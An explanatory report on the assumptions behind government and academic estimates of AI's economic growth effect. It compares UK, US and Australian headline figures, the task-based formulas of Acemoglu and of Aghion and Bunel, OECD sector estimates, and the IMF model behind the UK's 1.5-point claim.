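# The assumptions behind government estimates of economic growth from AI

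## What a government's AI growth figure claims

Government estimates of economic growth from artificial intelligence (AI) quantify how much more a country will produce because its firms, workers and public services use AI. Ministers quote these estimates when they launch AI strategies, and budget offices use them in forecasts of revenue and debt. The number that a government repeats is its headline figure, and similar-looking headline figures can measure different things.

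In a written answer of July 2025, the UK Treasury minister Lord Livermore cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity by "up to 1.5 percentage points a year" (Parallel Parliament, *Business*, 2025). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, projects that output in 2036 will be 1% higher than it would have been without AI (Bove, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, 2026). In *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), Australia's Productivity Commission estimates that AI will add about A$116 billion to output "over the next decade".

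### Output, productivity and the baseline

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists compare years using real GDP, which the Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) defines as output after removing the effects of price changes. British ministers sometimes quote gross value added (GVA), a similar measure that leaves out taxes and subsidies on products.

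If an economy produces 1,000 units of output a year with 100 workers, its labour productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour worked, is 10 units per worker. Suppose AI raises this by 5%, to 10.5 units. If all 100 people keep working, output rises to 1,050 units. If employment falls to 95, output falls to 997.5 units, so GDP shrinks slightly. Anyone who converts a productivity gain into an amount of GDP therefore has to assume something about jobs and hours. The Productivity Commission explicitly assumes that population, working hours and employment stay at current levels.

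Labour productivity can rise because firms get more out of the same workers and the same equipment. That is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and extra capital do not explain; Australian officials call it multifactor productivity. It can also rise because each worker has more equipment, software and buildings to work with, which economists call capital deepening. Standard growth accounting adds the two together:

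*growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker)*

Suppose new AI methods raise output in the invented economy from 1,000 to 1,020 with the same people and machines. TFP and labour productivity both rise by 2%. The better methods also make equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it, until capital per worker is 5% higher. If capital earns 40% of income, the extra equipment adds another 0.4 × 5% = 2% to output, bringing it to about 1,040. Labour productivity is now about 4% higher, while the TFP gain is still 2%. Two economists could therefore report productivity gains of 2% and 4% while agreeing about AI's effects. The Productivity Commission's corresponding estimates are 2.3% for multifactor productivity and about 4.3% for labour productivity.

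Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later works any faster because of it. Phillip Swagel, the CBO's director, told a Senate subcommittee that investment in generative AI, along with tax incentives, was helping to drive growth of 3.9% in business investment in 2026 (Swagel, *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, 2026). Trump administration officials predict that first-quarter growth could top 6% because of investment in factories and AI data centres, according to Reuters' *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). This kind of construction boom can end before any productivity gain appears, and the gain may never appear.

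All of these gains are measured against a baseline, the path the economy would have followed without the AI effect. Nobody observes that path, so estimators have to construct it. Two estimators who agree about AI can still produce different figures because they made different assumptions about the economy without it.

### One gain, six numbers

Suppose an economy's output would stay at 1,000 units without AI, and AI adds one percentage point to annual growth for ten years. Output is 1,010 after one year, 1,020.1 after two, and 1,000 × 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1,104.6 after ten. The total increase is a little more than 10% because each year's growth builds on the growth before it.

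The one point a year is a growth effect, which is the number of percentage points AI adds to the yearly growth rate. The 10.5% gap at the end is a level effect, which is how much larger output is at a given date than it would have been without AI. A press office could describe this economy in any of the following ways.

| Way of stating the gain | Value |
|---|---|
| Extra growth | 1 percentage point a year |
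| Output in year ten against the baseline | 10.5% larger |
| Gain in the final year | 104.6 units |
| Average yearly gain over the baseline | 56.7 units |
| Average amount by which the gain rises each year | 10.5 units |
| Cumulative gain over ten years | 566.8 units |

The largest amount in units is more than fifty times the smallest. "Average" is especially ambiguous here because it can refer to the 56.7 or to the 10.5. The UK's other well-known headline figure is "up to an average £47 billion" each year over a decade, and it is unclear from the phrase alone which kind of average this is.

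The phrase "over the next decade" can be misread in a similar way. Australia produces roughly A$2.7 trillion a year, and 4.3% of that is about A$116 billion, so the Australian figure of A$116 billion is the gain in a single year once the whole productivity increase has arrived. A casual reader would probably take it as the ten-year total, which would be more than five times as large if the gain grew by the same amount each year.

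The baseline's growth also matters, but it affects sums of money more than percentages. If the invented economy grows by 1.5% a year without AI and 2.5% with it, after ten years it produces 1,280.1 units with AI instead of 1,160.5 without. The gap is still about 10%, but it has grown from 104.6 units to 119.5. Applying a percentage to today's GDP therefore gives a smaller amount than applying the same percentage to a forecast of GDP in 2035.

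An estimate of faster growth also has to include how long it lasts. If an extra percentage point of annual growth stops after ten years, output stays about 10.5% above the baseline, compared with 35% if it stops after thirty. The Productivity Commission allows for something like the longer case, noting that AI may speed up scientific progress and so raise growth permanently.

The three official figures can be compared once they have an end date. The CBO's figure is 1%. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, gives the same projection as a growth effect of 0.1 percentage points over 2026 to 2036. The UK's 1.5 points a year would leave output about 16% larger if it lasted ten years. The Australian figure comes to 4.3%.

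### Ceilings and conditions

Much of that spread comes from where each number sits in its range of possible outcomes. The British figure, "up to 1.5 percentage points", is a ceiling, so a gain of 0.2 points, or no gain at all, would be consistent with it. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) develops its projections "so that they fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes". Australia's Productivity Commission considers gains above 2.3% likely, which makes its number closer to a floor. Treating the three as rival forecasts would exaggerate how far British officials disagree with American and Australian ones.

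Unlike "up to", "if fully adopted" makes the figure conditional on the adoption rate, the share of firms, workers or suitable tasks that actually use AI by a given date. Suppose full adoption would make the invented economy 10.5% larger. If only half of it adopts AI by year ten, and gains are proportional to adoption, output is about 5% larger. The 10.5% is the potential gain rather than a forecast. It can help a minister decide whether adoption deserves attention, but a finance ministry can't plan revenue around it without an estimate of how much adoption will happen.

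The UK government attached both a condition and a ceiling to each figure when it launched its AI plan in January 2025. In its press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), which the trade body ScotlandIS reposted, the IMF's estimate is "as much as" 1.5 points "if AI is fully embraced". The £47 billion that follows is an "up to" figure that applies "if fully realised". The government stated these qualifications openly, and Livermore kept them in the July answer ("if we embrace it fully and safely"), but they are easy to drop when somebody repeats the number.

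Wording can also drift in the other direction. Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) presented an estimate by the consultancy Public First that AI could create "over £400 billion" in economic value by 2030, "under the right conditions". Two years later, Public First's Stanton (2025) wrote in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* of "up to £400 billion" a year, half of it dependent on getting the workforce to use AI. The amount stayed the same but changed from a minimum to a maximum, and the later version estimated how much of it depended on one of the conditions.

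### AI's effect and a policy's effect

Even a perfect estimate of what AI will add does not measure what a government's AI policy will add, because firms would buy AI tools without a national strategy. In the invented economy, output in year ten would be 1,000 units without AI, 1,070 with AI but no government programme, and 1,080 with both. Of the 80 units AI adds, the programme accounts for 10, which is the figure to compare with its cost.

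Livermore's answer cited the IMF estimate and a government review of the barriers to using AI, and gave them as the reason for the government's promise to pay for the whole action plan. The review is relevant, since a programme that removes those barriers could raise adoption. But the 1.5 points are the gain from AI as a whole, and the case for the spending depends on how much adoption the plan causes that would not have happened anyway. The UK government's formal response to the plan, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), gives a delivery timeline for each of 50 recommendations but no growth estimate for any of them.

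Some estimates come closer to measuring what a policy could add, because they count only gains over the path a country is already on, including its use of AI. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* finds that closing the UK's AI "ambition gap" could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, relative to that path. This is still an upper limit on what a policy could achieve, because no known programme is certain to close the whole gap.

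The word "baseline" can mislead here because the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) baseline already includes wider use of generative AI. The baseline is the path of the budget and the economy if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are (CBO, 2026). The 1% gain compares that path with an imaginary economy without AI. A policy estimate instead compares it with the economy under a new law, and both include AI. AEI gives an example of a policy estimate, in which the CBO expects growth from the 2025 tax and spending law to reduce deficits by $280 billion over ten years and higher interest costs from the same law to add $405 billion.

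### How a figure reaches a strategy, and who uses it

Governments get their figures by four main routes.

- **Quoting an international body.** The UK's 1.5 points came from the IMF. The government borrows the institution's authority and does not need a model of its own.
- **Taking a figure from a consultancy.** The UK's action plan also contained a claim that AI could add £400 billion by 2030. In October 2026 the opposition's AI spokesman, Ben Spencer, asked for the evidence. The reply from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the number came from the Public First report, which Google had commissioned.
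- **Asking a public body to calculate one.** The Productivity Commission did this in Australia. Narayan's reply also gave a newer government assessment, which Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, traces to the UK science department's own model: £55 billion to £140 billion of GVA in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion. Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain" and did not withdraw the £400 billion. The newer range also covers investment in data as well as AI adoption, so it is not a pure AI figure.
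- **Adopting a budget forecaster's assumption.** The CBO has to settle on a number for AI, even a small one, because its projections of tax revenue rest on a forecast of the whole economy.

How a government gets its figure tends to be related to how it uses it. In Britain, the borrowed figures accompanied decisions about public investment: a twentyfold expansion of the state's AI computing capacity by 2030, "AI Growth Zones" with easier access to power and planning approval, and funding bids in the 2025 Spending Review. The Productivity Commission's estimate accompanied advice on regulation. It warned the Australian government that badly designed rules could stifle adoption, and recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The A$116 billion is the estimated gain from AI, not the amount the recommended approach to regulation would protect.

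In the United States, the AI growth figure feeds into federal budget projections. The law requires the CBO to give baseline projections to the budget committees of Congress, and the growth forecast behind them affects projected debt. The CBO expects growth of about 1.8% a year through 2036, including the effect of AI; AEI contrasts this with the administration's forecast of 3.0%. Reuters reports that the administration also cites AI productivity gains to argue for lower interest rates, as did Kevin Warsh when he was nominated to chair the Federal Reserve.

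Modest changes in such assumptions can have a large effect on projected deficits. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* that each of four less favourable economic scenarios would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027 to 2036. If the CBO has overestimated AI's contribution to growth, Congress will borrow more than it planned, while an underestimate may lead Congress to raise taxes or cut programmes unnecessarily.

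## The task-based formula used by academic economists

Economists have measured how much AI speeds up particular tasks, such as answering customers' questions or writing code. To estimate the effect on a whole economy from those measurements, academic economists usually multiply four numbers. Two well-known papers from 2024 use this method, but one estimates a gain ten times as large as the other.

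### From one task to the whole economy

The multiplication is based on Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises TFP by the size of the saving times that part's share of GDP.

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units of output a year and uses 100 units' worth of labour and equipment on bookkeeping. AI then cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20%. The same books now take 80 units' worth of resources, and the other 20 can produce something else. Output rises by about 2%, which is bookkeeping's 10% share times the 20% saving. With many parts of the economy, the savings add up:

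*proportional rise in TFP ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ*

Here *s* is each part's share of GDP and *c* is the proportional fall in its costs.

The sum leaves out how the economy adjusts to the savings. When bookkeeping gets cheaper, for example, prices change, firms buy more of it, and some bookkeepers find other work. These adjustments can be ignored when the savings are small because workers and machines in a competitive economy already earn about the same return wherever they are, so moving a few of them changes total output very little. The approximation gets worse when the savings are large, because they shift the shares themselves.

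Getting from the theorem to the task-based formula takes three steps.

1. Only some tasks are ones that AI could affect (exposure), and firms will use AI in only some of those (adoption). Exposure times adoption gives the share of GDP in which costs fall.
2. In those tasks AI reduces the cost of labour. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the total cost falls by the labour saving times labour's share of costs.
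3. All other tasks save nothing and drop out of the sum.

That leaves:

*TFP gain ≈ exposure × adoption × cost saving per task × labour share of costs*

The answer is a level effect at the end of the period, usually ten years. Dividing by ten gives an approximate yearly gain.

### The same formula, ten times the gain

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced this calculation in a 2024 working paper, later published as Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. With his inputs, tasks worth 200 units of the 1,000-unit economy are exposed to AI. Using AI is profitable in 23% of them, worth 46 units. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of those tasks, or 24.6 units, and AI saves 27% of that. The gain is 6.6 units, or 0.66% of output, after ten years.

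A few months later, Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France put different inputs into the formula in *AI and Growth* (2024). In their version, 600 units are exposed to AI, and using AI is profitable in 300 of them. Labour costs make up 171 of the 300, and AI saves 40% of the 171. The gain is 68.4 units, or 6.8%.

The MIT Stone Center's web page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the two papers' inputs side by side and lets readers enter their own values. The last two columns below show the result of replacing one author's input with the other's while keeping everything else the same.

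| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with Aghion and Bunel's value | Aghion and Bunel's gain with Acemoglu's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Adoption | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Labour share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** | | |

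Because the inputs multiply, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. Raising exposure to 60% adds 1.3 percentage points to Acemoglu's estimated gain, while lowering it to 20% takes 4.6 points off Aghion and Bunel's. Taking logarithms removes this problem by turning the multiplication into a sum. Measured this way, exposure explains 47% of the gap between the two estimates, adoption 33%, the cost saving 17% and the labour share 3%.

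### Where the inputs came from

Acemoglu's 20% exposure figure is based on a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged task by task whether a language model could make the work significantly faster. Aghion and Bunel quote 19.9% from that study and 18.5% for advanced countries from a similar one by the International Labour Organization. They prefer to base their own estimate on an IMF study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which looks at the abilities that jobs require and finds exposure of around 60% in the United States and 68% in the UK.

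The Pizzinelli study counts exposed jobs, while the other kind of study counts exposed tasks. IMF staff cite it in *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) when they write that nearly two-thirds of British workers are in exposed occupations. A lawyer's job can be exposed even if AI is no help with half of the lawyer's work. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study does not give a share of GDP, and assume that the share would be similar. So part of the largest difference between the two papers comes from counting jobs instead of tasks, and has little to do with how capable anyone thinks AI will be.

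There is still a good case for going above 20%. Eloundou and colleagues' basic measure describes what language models could do in 2023, and the formula uses it to predict output a decade later. The measure omits any task that AI has become useful for since 2023.

**Adoption.** Acemoglu's 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They compared the cost of an AI system with the wages it would save, and found that US firms would profit from using one in 23% of the tasks where it could do the job. Aghion and Bunel object that this is the share at current costs, so applying it to the next ten years assumes that AI will get no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also projected the share under different rates of cost decline. Aghion and Bunel combine these projections with an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year, and get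 a share of about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

Their objection is hard to answer, and accepting it on its own roughly doubles Acemoglu's result, to 1.4%. The replacement also has weaknesses. It still comes from computer vision, although Aghion and Bunel think generative AI would spread faster because it has progressed faster. Both papers also treat the share of tasks in which AI would be profitable as the share in which firms will use it, so they don't allow for firms that are slow or mistaken.

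Both papers estimate the cost saving per task by averaging the results of a few experiments. Acemoglu averages 40% for professional writing and 14% for customer service to get 27%. He leaves out a study of programmers because it measured one narrowly defined task. Aghion and Bunel include that study, which found 56%. For customer service they use 25%, the gain after a few months, instead of the 14% they report for the first month. Their three figures average 40%. Without the programmer study, their average would be 32.5%, so the two choices contribute about equally to the difference between the papers.

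Neither paper distinguishes carefully between extra output and lower cost. If a worker produces 40% more per hour, the labour cost of each unit falls by 29%, because 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.71. Using 29% instead of 40% would cut Aghion and Bunel's gain from 6.8% to 4.9%. Some of the experiments measured time saved, which needs no correction, so the true adjustment is probably smaller.

Aghion and Bunel had no better source for the labour share and kept Acemoglu's value of 57%. Acemoglu later used 53.5%, which is why two versions of the result are in circulation. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (April 2024) quoted an abstract that gives a gain of no more than 0.71%, which is what the formula produces with 57%.

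### How central is the central estimate?

Aghion and Bunel also give a range for each input: 18.5% to 68% for exposure, 23% to 80% for adoption and 27% to 40% for the cost saving. The lowest values together give a TFP gain of 0.07 percentage points a year, and the highest together give 1.24. They call their figure of 0.68 a median estimate.

The figure is the median only in the loose sense that it lies near the middle of the final range. It is based on 60% exposure, which is close to the top of the range for that input, and a 40% cost saving, which is the top of its range. Using the midpoint of every input would give 4.3% over ten years, or 0.43 percentage points a year. The printed equation also multiplies by ten at the end, where the arithmetic requires dividing by ten.

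Official documents can make these inputs even harder to tell apart. In an IMF staff paper for the 2026 consultation with the UK, Bellon and colleagues cite Aghion and Bunel for the claim that AI could support between 23% and 80% of tasks. That matches Aghion and Bunel's range for adoption, which applies only to tasks that are exposed to AI. Their range for exposure is 18.5% to 68%. The IMF paper reports that published estimates of the TFP gain over a decade range from below 1% to 35%.

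### The argument from electricity and computers

Aghion and Bunel check their result with a second method that uses no task data. They look at how much productivity growth rose during two earlier waves of technology and assume AI will raise it by the same amount.

In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were adopting electricity, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread, a difference of 0.8 points. Aghion and Bunel infer that AI should add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year over the next decade. Growth later fell back to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in the United States, and they expect it to fall back again once the whole economy has adopted AI.

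The timing of AI's gains needs a separate justification because electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Early electrified factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, where one shaft drove every machine and similar machines had to stand side by side. Output per worker rose only when small motors let owners arrange machines in the order the work was done, which led to the assembly line. Aghion and Bunel count AI's thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning began to replace hand-written rules, so the same delay would end about now.

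That starting date is a choice, and a thirty-year delay from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s, outside the forecast. The method omits the years 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War and reconstruction, but it still attributes the entire rise in growth to technology, although much else changed in Europe between 1913 and 1921. A more serious weakness is that it assumes AI belongs in the same class as electricity, which sceptics like Acemoglu doubt. The exercise is useful for showing that a gain of about one percentage point a year would be on the scale of the largest technological booms of the last century.

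### Converting TFP into labour productivity

The historical figures are for labour productivity, while the formula gives TFP, so the two are not directly comparable. The standard conversion starts from the growth-accounting equation, which adds the effect of capital deepening to TFP growth. Economists then assume that the economy reaches a steady state, the position in which it settles after adjusting fully to a change. There, capital per worker has grown by the same percentage as output per worker. Substituting one for the other gives:

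*growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP ÷ labour's share of income*

If labour earns two-thirds of income, the labour productivity gain is one and a half times the TFP gain. Acemoglu's estimate therefore rises from 0.07 to 0.1 percentage points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's formula estimate rises from 0.68 to about 1.0. This brings Aghion and Bunel's figure, which was below their historical range of 0.8 to 1.3, within that range.

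The weak point is the assumption that firms will have finished investing within ten years. If they have bought none of the extra equipment by then, the gain in labour productivity is no larger than the gain in TFP. If they have bought some of it, the gain in labour productivity would be between the TFP gain and the gain with full investment.

### The OECD's sector-by-sector version

Economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have developed the formula furthest. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The bottom of the TFP range is nearly four times Acemoglu's result, and the top is a little below Aghion and Bunel's.

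The OECD economists apply the formula to each sector separately. Slides from a 2025 talk by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, also titled *Miracle or Myth?*, list the inputs. The gain per task is 30% throughout. The exposure estimates come from Eloundou and colleagues and assume either the abilities of 2023 language models or "expanded capabilities", meaning that developers have built further software around those models. Adoption after ten years is 23% in the low scenario and 40% in the high one. The economists compare these rates with the spread of electricity, computers and the internet.

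The OECD economists multiply three factors instead of four because they leave out the labour share. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) explain that a worker who finishes a task sooner also frees the computer and the office space sooner, so AI saves capital as well as labour. Dropping the labour share from Acemoglu's calculation would raise the result from 0.66% to 1.24% without changing any assumption about AI. The omission is reasonable for desk work if firms eventually rent less space and buy fewer machines per unit of output, but less so if the equipment stands idle.

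#### When only some sectors improve

The OECD economists then combine the sectors in a general-equilibrium model, which covers the whole economy and lets prices, wages and sectors adjust to one another. This adds two effects to the simple sum. One raises the total, because when banking and software become cheaper, so do the products of every industry that buys them.

The other effect, which economists call Baumol's growth disease after William Baumol, lowers the estimate. People do not want unlimited amounts of whatever has become cheap. If AI makes auditing far more productive, the price of audits will fall, but companies will not order many times more of them. Auditing will then shrink as a share of GDP, and further improvements in it will add less to growth. In the slides' example, TFP in US manufacturing of computers and electronics rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the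 industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

Suppose AI doubles productivity in sectors that make up a quarter of the economy and does nothing elsewhere. If those sectors keep their quarter share of spending, total output rises by 19%. If people instead keep consuming everything in the old proportions, output rises by 14%, because most of the freed workers have to move to the sectors that did not improve. With a tenfold rise in productivity, the gains are 78% and 29%. The task-based formula holds spending shares constant, so it overstates the gain. The error grows with the size of the improvement and is negligible for gains as small as Acemoglu's.

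In the OECD model, the drag on growth gets worse if workers cannot move into the slow sectors, even though that movement seems to cause the drag. If every auditor remains an auditor, they produce more audits than clients want, and the price of audits falls further. Filippucci and colleagues therefore assume in their pessimistic scenarios that demand is inelastic and that workers and capital cannot change sector. In one of these scenarios, AI raises productivity by 100% in the three most exposed sectors and by only 14% everywhere else. In another, robots extend the gains to physical work, and the total gain is larger because fewer sectors lag behind.

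#### The range for the UK and the United States

The 2025 G7 paper extends the estimates from the United States to the other six G7 economies. Each of its three scenarios uses the adoption curve of an older technology. The paper reports gains in percentage points of annual labour productivity growth.

| Scenario | Adoption as fast as | AI capabilities | Range across the G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | electricity | 2023 language models | 0.2–0.4 |
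| Medium | computers and the internet | expanded | 0.5–1.0 |
| Fast | mobile phones | expanded | 0.8–1.3 |

The UK and the United States have the largest gains, at 0.4 to 1.3 points, and Italy and Japan the smallest, at 0.2 to 0.8. Filippucci and colleagues attribute this to differences in industry mix and AI adoption. The five most exposed sectors, which include finance, professional services and computing, make up about a quarter of the US economy and 23% of the British one, compared with around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany. AI also spreads further in some countries, reaching between 30% and about 60% of firms by 2034 in the United States, Canada, the UK and Germany, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

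"Use" here means regular use in a firm's core business, a stricter definition than most surveys apply. The OECD economists found no comparable survey for the UK, so they estimated current adoption from the country's skills, digital infrastructure and mix of industries. The British range therefore depends on a statistical estimate of adoption today as well as a forecast of adoption in 2034.

Later OECD figures have tended to be higher. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review article by OECD economists, gives 0.3 to 0.7 points for US TFP. By December 2025, the abstract of a conference version of *Miracle or Myth?* gave 0.3 to 0.9 points (quoted by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary in *奇跡か伝説か?*, 2025). The top of the range for US labour productivity rose from 0.9 to 1.3 points. Faster adoption can account for almost all of that increase,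 since the highest adoption rate assumed rose from 40% to about 60% of firms, and 0.9 × 60/40 is 1.35.

These numbers are large compared with recent growth. Labour productivity in the G7 grew by an average of 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023, according to the OECD report discussed in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). Even the bottom of the medium scenario would nearly double that rate. The OECD has since added trade between countries in *AI meets trade* (2026), which estimates gains in real income per person and again finds that they vary widely.

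The "up to 1.5 percentage points a year" that ministers quote is slightly above what the OECD economists expect for the UK if British firms take up AI as quickly as people took up mobile phones and the technology also improves. More recently, the IMF's own staff (Bellon and colleagues) cited a lower range of 0.1% to 0.5% a year for British TFP, which converts to roughly 0.15 to 0.75 points of labour productivity.

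### What the formula leaves out

#### Omissions that make the result too high

Firms that adopt AI have to retrain staff, reorganise work and buy new systems, and the formula does not subtract these adjustment costs. While firms are paying them, the measured gain will be smaller than the formula predicts. Aghion and Bunel accept that AI requires reorganisation and investment, but their thirty-year timeline implies that most of the delay is over. The OECD economists account for the delay with adoption curves that start slowly, speed up and level off, but these curves leave out the adjustment costs of firms that do adopt.

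Acemoglu has another reason for thinking that even 0.66% is too high. The experiments behind the cost saving mostly tested tasks that AI can learn easily, where it is clear what a good result looks like. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, so AI has less to learn from and Acemoglu expects smaller savings. This argument becomes weaker as AI systems get better at harder tasks. Aghion and Bunel do not lower their estimate to account for these tasks.

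Aghion and Bunel are more worried about competition. Growth in rich countries has slowed since the early 2000s despite smartphones and social networks. One explanation they discuss is that a few large technology firms came to control whole sectors and discouraged new entrants. During the computer boom, growth had about a decade to rise before this happened, but the same firms already dominate the data and computing power that AI depends on. They don't estimate the size of the effect, but they recommend changes to competition policy.

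#### Omissions that make the result too low

The formula leaves out capital deepening, so its result understates AI's effect on output per worker. Converting the result to labour productivity accounts for the equipment that firms buy in response to the TFP gain, but not for an investment boom that comes before it. OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* suggests that such spending may already explain part of recent labour productivity growth in the United States and elsewhere. If so, output per worker could for a time grow faster than the formula predicts, even if its TFP estimate is correct.

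A more serious gap is that the formula leaves out new tasks and products. It counts only cost savings on existing tasks, so a service that nobody could offer before AI contributes nothing. Applied to a list of tasks from 1900, it would have included electricity's savings on lighting and turning shafts but missed refrigerators and radio. Acemoglu replies that some of the new tasks will be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Such work can add to GDP while leaving people worse off. It is also unclear how much new products would show up in the statistics. Aghion and Bunel mention research suggesting that recent digital inventions mostly improved people's entertainment, and other research suggesting that official figures miss some of the benefit.

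The formula's largest potential omission is faster research. When AI makes a task such as bookkeeping cheaper, output rises once and growth then returns to its old rate. If AI also helps scientists and engineers find new ideas more quickly, it could raise the growth rate itself for as long as the effect lasts. Aghion and Bunel point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials. They say their estimate can be seen as a lower bound for this reason, and Bellon and colleagues likewise think current estimates could prove conservative. But Aghion and Bunel do not calculate the effect. They consider it highly uncertain how long laboratory testing will take, and a list of several million possible materials is worth little until that testing is done.

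## Simulated economies and the UK's £47 billion

A general-equilibrium model can include the capital deepening that the task-based formula leaves out, because firms in the model decide how much equipment to buy once AI makes equipment more useful. Economists at the IMF built such a model of the UK, and the British government's "1.5 percentage points a year" appears to come from it. About three-quarters of the gain behind that figure comes from extra capital.

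### Where the 1.5 points came from

The UK government's press release of January 2025 attributes the estimate to the IMF but cites no document. The figure matches one in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2024, in a chapter by Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024) on slowing global growth. In a two-page box in that chapter, Marina Tavares puts the UK's expected productivity gain from AI at 0.9% to 1.5% a year, and the government quoted the top of that range. The range for the whole world is 0.1% to 0.8%.

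Tavares took the results from a model built with two other economists. The three later published a version of it in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), which mainly examines who would gain and lose from AI and was not meant to forecast British growth. They chose the UK because its workers are highly exposed to AI and because a British survey records what households own as well as what they earn.

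### How the simulated economy works

The model divides British workers into 100 income groups and treats each group as a sector of the economy. Every sector's work consists of many small tasks, some of which machines can do.

1. AI increases the number of tasks that machines can do. Firms hand these tasks over because a machine does them about 30% more cheaply. Workers keep their jobs, but firms need less of their labour, which pushes their wages down.
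2. Firms need more capital to do the extra tasks. The return on capital rises and households build up more of it, though not enough to bring the return back to its old level.
3. Some workers become more valuable alongside AI, which the economists call complementarity. A judge can use AI to analyse documents, for example, but few societies would let it give the ruling unsupervised. The model gives such workers' sectors a larger weight in total output. Because the weights have to add up to one, other sectors' weights shrink, so this step mostly moves income between workers.
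4. In one scenario AI also makes the whole economy more productive, especially in the jobs that it complements.

The economists compare the steady states before and after AI. Tavares reports a lower scenario, which includes displacement and complementarity, and an upper one, which adds the general productivity gain.

| Change between steady states | Lower scenario | Upper scenario |
|---|---|---|
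| Output | almost 10% | 16% |
| TFP | a small increase | almost 4% |

Both scenarios need an assumption about how much work AI will shift from people to machines. Labour's share of British income fell by 5.5 percentage points between 1980 and 2014, while firms were automating routine work, and the IMF's economists assumed that AI would cause another fall of the same size. They acknowledge that trade, higher profit margins and weaker trade unions also reduced labour's share in those years, so the assumption probably overstates the effect of automation. They also assumed that firms would adopt AI to its maximum potential, so the government's condition, "if AI is fully embraced", accurately describes the simulation.

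### The 1.5 points are mostly extra capital

Tavares does not say how the range of 0.9% to 1.5% was calculated or which kind of productivity it measures, but it almost certainly refers to output per worker. Over ten years, growth of 0.9% a year compounds to 9.4% and growth of 1.5% a year to 16%, which match the output gains in the two scenarios. Output per worker rises exactly as much as output in this model because nobody loses or gains a job. The TFP gain in the upper scenario is only about 0.4% a year.

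The 1.5 points that ministers quote as the IMF's estimate were an assumption that the IMF's economists fed into the model. In the upper scenario, they chose the size of the general productivity gain so that workers' productivity would grow by close to 1.5 percentage points a year over the first ten years. They considered this cautious, because it was at the low end of the firm-level studies discussed by Briggs and Kodnani, two economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The model did produce the 0.9% at the bottom of the range, although that figure depends heavily on the 5.5-point shift taken from history.

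In the IMF's simulation, a TFP gain of 4% raises output by 16%. The standard steady-state conversion gives a gain of less than 7% if capital earns 40% of income. The simulated gain is larger because AI also raises capital's share of income. If that share rises from 40% to 45.5% and each unit of capital earns the same return as before, the capital stock has to grow about 14% more than output. Putting this and the TFP gain into the growth-accounting equation raises output by about 18%. The interest rate also rises by almost 0.4 percentage points in the simulation, which makes capital more expensive and reduces the estimate to about 15%. The IMF's 16% lies between these two estimates.

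The upper scenario requires Britain to finance very large investment as well as to use AI well. Some of the extra output would go on replacing equipment as it wears out, and GDP does not subtract that output.

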